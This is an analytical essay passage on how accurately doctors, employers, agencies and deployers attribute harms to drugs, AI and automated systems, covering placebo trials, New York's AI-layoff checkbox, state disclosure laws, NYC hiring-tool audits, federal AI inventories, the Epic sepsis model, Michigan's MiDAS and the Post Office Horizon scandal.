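The right answer in these disputes is uncertain or contested. Drug trials offer a rare chance to test causal judgments against a known answer. In many trials, some patients receive the drug and others a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which. When a patient has an adverse event, such as nausea, the doctor judges whether the treatment caused it, usually choosing from "unrelated", "unlikely", "possible", "probable" and "definite". If the patient was taking the placebo, the drug cannot have caused the event.

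Patients given a placebo still have many adverse events. *Incidence of Placebo Adverse Events in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Chacón, Enrico and colleagues, 2018) combined ten cancer trials with 11,143 patients and found severe or life-threatening events in 18% of patients given a placebo.

*Statistical controversies in clinical research* (Le-Rademacher et al., 2017) examined doctors' judgments about what caused adverse events in nine placebo-controlled trials with 2,155 patients. Doctors wrongly attributed a significant proportion of the placebo groups' events to the treatment, and overestimated how often the treatment caused harm. An earlier conference abstract, *Adverse event (AE) attribution in symptom intervention and cancer prevention trials* (2016), gives figures for seven trials.

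| Treatment tested | Events in placebo group | Judged at least possibly related | Judged probably or definitely related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoetin alfa | 1,378 | 12% | 2% |
| Iron | 1,085 | 24% | 3% |
| Aspirin | 31 | 55% | 7% |
| Metformin | 46 | 57% | 7% |
| Sulindac | 145 | 19% | 0% |
| Myoinositol | 211 | 29% | 0% |
| Atorvastatin, sulindac or a prebiotic | 84 | 37% | 2% |
| All seven trials | 2,980 | about 20% | about 2% |

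The abstract emphasizes that doctors misattributed up to half of the events, but the two highest shares come from the trials with the fewest events. The share for all events pooled is 20% (bottom row). The abstract also cites an earlier study of two cancer treatment trials in which the share was 50%, so the rate may depend on the kind of treatment. *Rice Bran Arabinoxylan Compound and Quality of Life (RBAC-QoL) of Cancer Patients* reports a very small trial in which doctors rated only two of the placebo group's 50 events as possibly related.

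Most of the apparent errors were answers of "possible". A doctor who doesn't know whether the patient took the drug may be right to think it possible that the drug caused the nausea, so the error comes partly from counting "possible" as yes. The doctors' specificity was about 80% if "possible" counts as yes and about 98% if it doesn't. In 950 cases where AI played no part, a specificity of 80% would produce 190 false declarations, and one of 98% would produce 19. A form that asks whether AI "may have contributed" could therefore yield ten times as many false reports as one that asks whether it probably did, even if the people filling it in believed the same things.

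The doctors were also inconsistent. When the same event recurred in the same patient on placebo, they changed their judgment in 298 of 1,134 cases, or 26%. Some changes may have been sensible, since a headache's return every week is new information. But Le-Rademacher and colleagues call such judgments unreliable and subjective, and recommend dropping them wherever a blinded, randomized comparison can measure the drug's effect. George, Barata and colleagues also call the process often unreliable in their review, *Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials*, though Le-Rademacher was among its many authors.

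Placebo groups can reveal false alarms but not missed side effects, so these percentages do not measure sensitivity. Comparing the judgments in both groups can help if the drug causes many adverse events. *Effect of minocycline on changes in affective behaviors, cognitive function, and inflammation*, a small trial of the antibiotic, found no significant association between doctors' judgments of 698 events and the patient's group. But minocycline caused no detectable increase in any adverse event, so even perfect judgments might have shown no association.

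Deployers, unlike the doctors, might under-report what their systems caused. The doctors knew the drugs' usual side effects and most often over-reported common complaints such as fatigue and nausea. They also had little to lose by writing "possible", whereas a hospital that writes it on an insurer's form may pay a higher premium.

### Structured scales and agreement between raters

Medical researchers have tried to make these judgments more consistent by replacing general impressions with fixed questions, such as the ten on the widely used Naranjo scale. A doctor adds two points if the event began after the patient took the drug and subtracts one if it did not. The doctor adds two more if the event returned when the patient took the drug again, and subtracts one if something else could have caused it. The total rates the drug's role from "doubtful" to "definite".

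Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, turned the questions into a flowchart because doctors often had to answer "unknown". They measured how well raters agreed with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The seven people who designed the flowchart reached a kappa of 0.48 on the cases they had used to develop it and 0.60 on 40 new ones. With the Naranjo scale, they reached 0.45 and 0.44 on the same two sets.

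Other raters did worse. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four experienced specialists assess 48 suspected drug reactions in South African hospitals, with two using the flowchart on each case. The pairs chose the same category in 46% of cases. Chance would have produced agreement in about 26%, so kappa was 0.27. With a World Health Organization method that relies more on general judgment, the pairs agreed in 71% of cases and kappa was 0.61. The sample was small and the estimates are imprecise, but the more detailed procedure did not guarantee more agreement.

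Some disagreement came from the raters' habits. Whichever method they used, one tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". The flowchart also gave no instructions for cases where several drugs might have combined to cause a reaction. A similar scale for AI incidents would constantly have this problem, since vague instructions, excessive permissions and mistaken outputs often act together. Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that they were right.

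One of the Naranjo questions suits software better than patients. Doctors often can't give someone a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but the hospital in the deletion example could restore a test copy of its system and repeat the instruction. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong records in 60 of 100 runs, while only three of 50 technicians do so when they receive the same instruction and the same account. By Dawid and Musio's formula, the probability that using the agent made the difference is at least

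1 − 0.06/0.60 = 90%

provided that the test reproduces the original conditions and the technicians resemble the one who would otherwise have done the job. The hospital would need to have kept the exact instruction, the permissions and the version of the model. Amazon may have had all of these for the December interruption, but nobody outside the company could run the test.

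## How employers answer when asked whether AI caused layoffs

American employers seem to answer differently about whether AI caused layoffs depending on where they give their reasons, even though managers decide on layoffs and so should know more about the causes than an engineer does after an outage. In public announcements, employers attributed about a fifth of the job cuts they planned in 2026 to AI. But no employer is known to have blamed AI for any job cuts on New York's official layoff form, which has included a question about technology since March 2025.

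### New York's checkbox

Laws called WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) acts generally require larger American employers to warn the government before a mass layoff. In January 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state's labor department to collect more data through these notices. Since March 2025, the form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), written by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. An employer that ticks the box has to name the technology.

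In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* notes that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the companies that filed, and that all three had discussed adopting AI tools.

On December 3, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notices citing AI. The article refers to "the year since" the change, although about 20 months had passed, so it may repeat the count from the spring, which makes it weaker evidence about notices filed in the summer and autumn.

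The labor department added the question without any change to the WARN statute. As National Law Review points out, employers may therefore be unsure whether they have to answer, whether their AI software counts as "technological innovation or automation", and whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs or just one of them.

### How surprising is a count of zero?

Suppose that a share q of employers cut jobs because of AI, and that each of these employers ticks the box with probability s. The chance that none of n employers ticks it is

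(1 − qs)ⁿ

For 160 employers, this gives the following chances of seeing no declarations at all.

| Employers that cut jobs because of AI | If all of them tick the box | If one in ten ticks it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 45% |

If AI had caused layoffs at 2% of the employers and they all answered accurately, a count of zero would be unlikely, and at 5% it would be almost impossible. A count of zero would be unsurprising if nine in ten of the affected employers left the box blank.

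The calculation assumes that employers answer independently, but a few law firms could be advising many of them. If those firms all recommend leaving the box blank, 160 blank boxes reflect little more than their advice. The calculation also leaves out every employer that never had to file, including those that shrank by not replacing people who left.

The question covers more than AI, which makes the zero more surprising. A supermarket that replaced cashiers with self-service checkouts should tick the box, and so should a warehouse that replaced packers with robots. Employers were automating jobs long before chatbots, so more of them should have something to declare than if the question covered only AI. The form probably missed some cases, but we can't tell how many from the zero.

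### Challenger's count of announced cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of these, or 21%, according to Giella, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

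According to CFO Dive, Challenger's researchers collect announcements from sources such as public statements and government filings, then sort the cuts by the reason given. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses that the result reflects what employers say and does not independently measure what drove each cut. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for legislators, leaves out that qualification when it cites Challenger's figure for 2025, stating that AI "was responsible for" 54,836 announced layoffs.

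The 21% and New York's zero cover different sets of job cuts. A WARN notice concerns a particular layoff that is about to happen. CME Group (2023) warns that Challenger's count does not separate imminent cuts from distant ones, or layoffs from jobs that disappear as people leave. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. Much of that increase probably came from this plan, and some of the jobs may be eliminated through retirement, without a layoff notice.

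Challenger's count and New York's layoff notices also treat location differently. Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns cuts to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement states, according to its *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026). A Manhattan bank that closes an office in Texas could therefore add to Challenger's New York total without having to file a notice in New York.

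Challenger also counts jobs, whereas the New York figure counts companies. Suppose 100 companies announce cuts. Five cite AI and cut 4,200 jobs each, and the other 95 cut about 830 each. AI then accounts for 21% of the jobs but only 5% of the companies. That is much closer to New York's zero, but by the formula above, zero out of 160 companies would still be very unlikely if all of them answered accurately.

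Fortune (2024) described Challenger's early figures for AI layoffs as including cuts that freed up money to hire people with AI skills, as well as cuts where AI had taken over tasks. CME Group (2026) reports that Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April 2026 that AI was replacing the money for jobs, whether or not it was replacing the individual jobs. A company that dismisses 200 marketing staff to pay for data centers may well say that AI was the reason. It could also leave New York's box blank in good faith, because no technology is doing the marketing work.

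### Employers' changing willingness to name AI

The number of job cuts attributed to AI has risen too abruptly to track the technology's effect on jobs. In the first half of 2025, employers explicitly blamed AI for only 75 cuts and attributed about 20,000 to technology more generally. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some AI cuts were hidden under the label "technological update", CFO Dive reported. By the end of November, the AI total was above 54,000. AI improved during those months, but probably not enough to go from eliminating almost no jobs to eliminating tens of thousands.

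The figures for 2026 are just as uneven. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, the highest monthly figure recorded, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). From August to October, they cited it for roughly 8,600 in total, about 6% of all announced cuts. In November, the share was 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A few large announcements can cause swings like these, so one month's percentage is weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

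Total announced cuts meanwhile fell 41% from the first 11 months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. Much of that drop reflects the exceptional cuts to the federal government in 2025, but even without government jobs the total fell by more than a fifth. If AI had caused many extra layoffs, we might expect the total to have risen. Employers may partly have been citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Alternatively, AI may have eliminated more jobs while other causes eliminated far fewer.

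### Why the two channels disagree

AI may have caused few of the layoffs reported in New York. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. The NYC Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?* (2026) found that new unemployment claims in the city held fairly steady, apart from a jump in health care that a nurses' strike probably caused. More than 90% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* likewise reported no effect on employment. This is good evidence against mass replacement, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed to 2% or 5% of layoffs, which would be enough to make 160 blank boxes surprising.

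Sometimes the cause is too diffuse for a manager to name. A publisher might give its editors an AI tool, stop replacing those who leave, merge two departments and then cut 60 jobs after a bad quarter. Its chief executive can mention AI in a speech about the company's future without saying which jobs AI eliminated. The form requires a yes or no about those 60 people, and an employer that answers yes must name a product. Andy Challenger's remark about money fits this explanation, but nobody has asked the New York employers how they reached their answers.

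Naming AI as a cause can also hurt an employer. In early 2024, Andy Challenger told Fortune that his firm was "certainly undercounting" AI cuts, because any company that mentioned AI attracted headlines for about a month. Fear of publicity explains less now that employers volunteer AI as a reason for thousands of cuts. Legal caution fits the pattern better, because it applies more strongly to a state form than to a press release. Ticking the box gives unions and former employees a specific admission to use in a dispute, and the employer gains nothing from it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, expects little from the checkbox until the state clearly explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

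In public, by contrast, a company can make layoffs look like progress by attributing them to AI, whereas blaming falling sales would mean admitting a problem. The California committee's analysis cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the careers website Resume.org, in which 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". This is the most direct evidence of exaggeration, but the managers may have emphasized a real cause rather than invented one, and online surveys of managers can attract people who are not managers.

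The same company could easily avoid naming AI on the form out of legal caution and cite it in public because it makes the company look good. Those motives, together with the differences in population, could produce the whole gap. New York's zero and Challenger's national figure of 21% are therefore both poor evidence of the share of layoffs that AI caused.

A researcher could learn more by matching each company's public announcement to its notice for the same layoff. If a company tells investors that AI lets it cut 300 jobs in New York and then leaves the box on its notice blank, at least one of the two is misleading. If such contradictions are rare, the two figures differ mainly because they cover different layoffs. The Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley notices don't settle this, since a company can adopt AI and still lay people off for another reason.

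### One restructuring under three state laws

Two other states have written the question into law, each with a different causal standard. Since October 1, 2026, Section 26 of Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has required employers that send the state's Labor Department a notice under the federal WARN Act to disclose whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". The statute's "shall disclose" wording makes an answer mandatory, whereas employers in New York might treat the question as optional.

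California's SB 951, signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect in July 2027. According to the official digest, available in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the law covers layoffs "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions". The employer's notice must describe the job functions the technology will take over. The state will publish summaries of the notices and a quarterly statewide total.

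An earlier draft covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by such technology. Almost any employer could have avoided that standard by citing one other reason, such as a weak quarter. The committee's amendments added "in substantial part" and moved the duty into California's existing WARN law, which covers workplaces with at least 75 employees and layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) confirms that those thresholds did not change.

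To see how the standards differ, suppose an insurer in any of the three states lays off 100 claims staff in one month. It has lost a large contract, which eliminates 85 of the jobs, and its new software reads claim forms well enough to eliminate the other 15.

| Where the insurer answers | What it has to judge | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Whether technology "contributed" | Yes |
| Connecticut | Whether the layoffs are "related to" its use of AI or another technological change | Yes |
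| California | Whether AI or automation caused them "in whole or in substantial part" | Arguably no, since it explains 15 of 100 jobs |
| Public announcement, for Challenger's count | Which reason to give | AI for 100 jobs, 15 or none, depending on the announcement |

The insurer could honestly give any of these answers. In California, it could also treat the 15 job losses as a separate layoff. AI alone caused those losses, but a layoff of 15 people would be too small to require a notice. The number of declared AI layoffs would then depend on whether the insurer made the two cuts together or separately.

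Suppose the insurer lost the contract because its client had started to process claims with AI. In New York, technology would count as contributing to all 100 job losses. In Connecticut, the insurer could argue that the 85 were unrelated to its own use of AI, although "another technological change" might still cover them. The California digest refers to AI replacing positions but does not specify whose AI. Employers may find it hard to recognize jobs lost to a customer's or competitor's AI, and these forms are not well designed to identify them.

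None of the three forms records jobs that employers stop filling. Earlier versions of SB 951 would have required a notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, but the digest of the enacted law no longer includes that requirement. A separate New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. As of late August, the legislature had passed the bill and its sponsors were urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

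A federal proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. A single national form would remove the differences between states, but employers would still have to estimate how many people they would have employed without AI, which is harder than ticking a box.

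### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot to handle incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, a claim it had to defend when the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, disputed it. The union said call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission.

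In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologized. It said its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors and that the roles were not redundant. Affected staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

The bank's claim about the bot and the union's claim about rising calls could both have been true. If customers would have made 5,000 more calls a week that month without the bot, and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 3,000 more calls a week than before. The bank would have needed more people even though the bot worked.

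The bank's figure also looks small for 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or roughly nine people's working week. To occupy 45 people full time, each call would have to last about 50 minutes. This is only a rough check, because call center staff do other work between calls and the bank may have had further reasons for the cuts. But it requires only the bank's own number and a guess at the length of a call, so the bank could have done it before announcing the layoffs.

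The union could challenge the claim because its members were answering the phones and could see that the queues had not shrunk. A government office that receives a layoff notice cannot observe the workplace in this way. If the bank had only ticked a box on such a notice, the record would have shown 45 jobs lost to AI, and the mistake might never have been discovered.

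## Cases where outside reviewers checked deployers' claims

Unlike Commonwealth Bank's staff, outsiders cannot see into the workplace, so they have to check a deployer's claim against public documents, data or the deployer's own replies. They can sometimes prove the claim wrong this way, but sometimes they find only that no outsider can tell whether it is true.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools they use in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor compares how the tool treats people of different races and sexes. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

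The duty applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Each employer decides whether it meets that description, so it must judge how much the score determines who gets the job. Suppose two firms use the same résumé-scoring software. Recruiters at one firm interview the ten applicants with the highest scores. Recruiters at the other say they treat the score as one factor among several, but they hardly ever interview anyone outside the top ten. The second firm may sincerely conclude that the law does not cover it.

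*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested what an outsider could learn from the published audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

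An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law, and a job seeker cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They and Consumer Reports, a consumer organization, also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside those firms could check that answer, because it depended on how recruiters used the scores.

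The 391 employers were sampled at random from an unusual list of 511, mainly large internship providers and firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. The list also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search, so the 5% rate of published audits may be too high for employers of this kind. But the students may have missed some audits, because employers often placed them deep in their websites.

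The audits that employers did publish were very favorable. They give an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

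Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and 40 have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 30 of the 60 favorable audits and one of the 40 unfavorable ones, about 3% of the published audits will be unfavorable. Employers also have a reason to be selective, because a discrimination lawsuit based on their own audit could cost more than the city's fines, which could in theory reach $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. Non-disclosure is the likely error here, but the evidence for it is limited to auditors' recollections and one missing document.

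New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to find violations of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's work. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department's checks on employers were inaccurate.

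AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* says that the department examined 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department identified, the department had found about 6% of them. But some may not have been violations, because a company could still have argued that the law did not cover its tool.

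The department mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to report a problem reached the right place. Applicants also rarely know that software has scored them. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale advises employers in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

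### Government lists of AI systems

Most US federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI systems every year. These lists don't cover the systems' effects, but an agency cannot report harm from a system it doesn't know it uses. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the reporting of all 23 large civilian agencies.

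Twenty agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and three reported none. GAO compared the 20 lists with the government's instructions. Five lists were comprehensive, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was still in development. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

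This check could reveal blank fields or entries that did not belong, but it was poorly suited to finding unlisted systems. The 15 out of 20 is therefore only the share of agencies whose listed entries were faulty. An agency could have left out half its systems, deliberately or not, and still been among the five with comprehensive entries.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their lists. All of these recommendations were still open in GAO's 2024 progress notes, though some agencies may have improved since. Agencies' own accounts of their progress also seem to have needed checking. The Department of Homeland Security offered its 2023 list as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its list but did not give GAO the updated version to review.

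Two later investigations of single agencies did look for missing systems. The Small Business Administration (SBA) believed it had no AI to report from 2021 to 2023. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that the SBA had been using a machine-learning system to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. Officials explained that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer, so their answer was probably honest but covered only what that office knew.

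In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal inventory of 21 AI uses and announced on its website that it would publish one by December, but it did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions. When the SBA did publish an inventory, in March 2026, it gave 2025 operational dates for seven systems that, according to its officials, were still in early development and had no end users.

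GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines a June 2025 internal inventory from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, that listed 126 active uses of AI. Auditors found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth of the entries did not give the system's status or stage of development.

The auditors also read other documents and interviewed the officials in charge, and found that the inventory omitted entire systems. It left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometric data, and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Officials knew about the reporting process but had not understood that it applied to systems run by contractors. The investigators said they might have left some tools out to avoid revealing them to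 people outside law enforcement.

Other systems appeared on the list very late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify employees and other users who might threaten its systems, but did not list it until June 2025. Anyone asking the IRS about AI incidents in 2023 or 2024 would have received an answer based on a list that omitted the tool.

The IRS disputed some of GAO's criticisms. One inventory entry covered a model that three units used to choose tax returns for audit, one for research and two for enforcement. GAO thought each use needed its own entry because the risks differed, so by its standard the inventory undercounted. The IRS regarded them as one use with one goal. It accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but it had suspended its own quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. Officials said they preferred partial entries to none.

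State and city governments also have trouble identifying their own AI tools. An audit of four New York State agencies found confusion over whether their existing tools counted as AI, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). New York City still lacked a complete inventory in 2026 and relied on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city similarly asks private employers to decide whether they use a covered tool.

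### The Epic sepsis model

A correct listing of a system does not show whether the system works. Hundreds of American hospitals have installed a model from the records company Epic that estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital that relies on the model's scores assumes that they are accurate for its own patients. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them internally.

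Outside researchers tested the model by comparing the scores in patients' records with whether those patients later developed sepsis. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5.

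In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the first version of Epic's sepsis model did substantially worse on their hospital's patients than expected from Epic's own figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of that version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good.

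The model's design may explain some of this range. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version gave each piece of patient data a fixed weight. Those weights could suit one hospital's patients and record-keeping better than another's. The tests also differed. Doctors define sepsis in several ways, so researchers can disagree about which patients had it. Many tests also use only the highest score a patient received during the whole stay, so a model could do well on them even if it gave high scores only after doctors had started treatment.

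Epic released a second version in November 2022, which it trains on each hospital's own data. The multicenter study tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results are much better than most people would expect from the first version's record, and the older results should not count against hospitals that have since switched.

The study still found many alerts, most of them likely to be false alarms given the hospitals' patient mix, and wide variation in performance between institutions.

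A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts, because most patients never develop sepsis. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients develop it, and the model flags 160 of them along with 10% of everyone else. Staff will receive 160 correct alerts and 980 false ones. If they learn to ignore the alerts, the model may save few lives even though its scores are accurate.

The error in this case was a missed effect, not an attempt by hospitals to hide the first version's poor results. Hospitals that had never compared its scores with their patients' diagnoses had no results of their own. The study of the second version recommends that each hospital make that comparison for itself.

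### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan unemployment agency's automated system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of benefit fraud. Each finding was the state's claim that a particular person had cheated, and people had to repay benefits and pay penalties as a result.

The agency and the US Department of Labor later jointly reviewed 22,427 of these cases. They concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the result led Congressman Sander Levin to call for a review of every case the system had decided automatically.

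The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency overturned a smaller share of cases in later batches. By May 2017, it had reviewed 14,454 of a further 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 (47.5%), according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In August, it finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts the number reversed at about 44,000.

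All three percentages can be correct because they describe different sets of cases. If the final count includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 58% of the rest. The 93% figure is therefore too high as an error rate for all the state's fraud findings, although 70% is also terrible for a system that accuses people of fraud.

The main cause of the errors was wage averaging. In 72% of the reversals reported in May, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives him $500 for every week, so he appears to have been working while he claimed to be unemployed. In such cases the agency found a real discrepancy but attributed it to the wrong cause.

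However, some of the people whose cases were reversed may really have worked while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging method, so the state agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. The reversal rates therefore measure how many findings the state could no longer support, which is probably somewhat more than the number that were false.

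The review also covered only people the state had accused, so it could not show how much fraud the system had missed or provide an estimate of sensitivity. The review was not fully independent, because the agency reviewed its own decisions, though with federal involvement and under political pressure. The agency had reasons to defend its old findings, which makes its admission of 44,000 reversals more credible. The agency also refunded more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

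### The Post Office and Horizon

Michigan corrected most of its findings within about four years. The UK Post Office defended Horizon, its accounting software made by Fujitsu, for much longer. Horizon is not AI, but the dispute was about whether the system or a person caused the loss, a question that deployers of AI also face after a failure.

Sub-postmasters, who run local Post Office branches, used the Horizon software to record their transactions. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office maintained that the data was right and often accused the sub-postmaster of theft. In the decade or so it pursued these cases, about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 were not convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

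Those trials were outside checks, and they mostly endorsed a false claim. A check could fail this way if, for example, Horizon recorded a £2,000 deposit twice. An auditor who carefully counted the branch's cash would find £2,000 less than Horizon showed, which would seem to confirm a theft. To find the error, the auditor would need evidence of the deposit from outside Horizon, such as the customer's receipt.

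In 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters sued, the High Court ruled that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, has since looked further into what people in the organization knew. Its *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concludes that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon Online, the version introduced in 2010, sometimes produced "illusory" gains and losses. Williams was satisfied that a number of employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

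According to the same volume, RTÉ reports, senior people had also known that the earlier version could make errors, and the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The volume deals mainly with the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and Williams left the detailed evidence about who knew what for a later one. The Post Office's *Horizon & Inquiry* gives 2026 as the expected date for the second volume.

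The Post Office gave the wrong cause and did not disclose what it knew internally. That knowledge separates its claim from an honest mistake, but knowledge in an organization is rarely in one place. An engineer at Fujitsu may have known about a bug that the Post Office lawyer preparing a prosecution had never heard of. The lawyer's statement could then have been sincere even though the organization as a whole had the information to correct it. An insurer or regulator that wants a reliable attestation should therefore ask who the signer consulted as well as what the signer believes.

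### Why the cases give no overall error rate

These results can't be combined into one meaningful figure for how often deployers are wrong, because they measure different things. Michigan's 70% is a share of accusations, GAO's 15 out of 20 is a share of lists with at least one fault, and the Comptroller's 17 is a count of possible violations among 32 companies.

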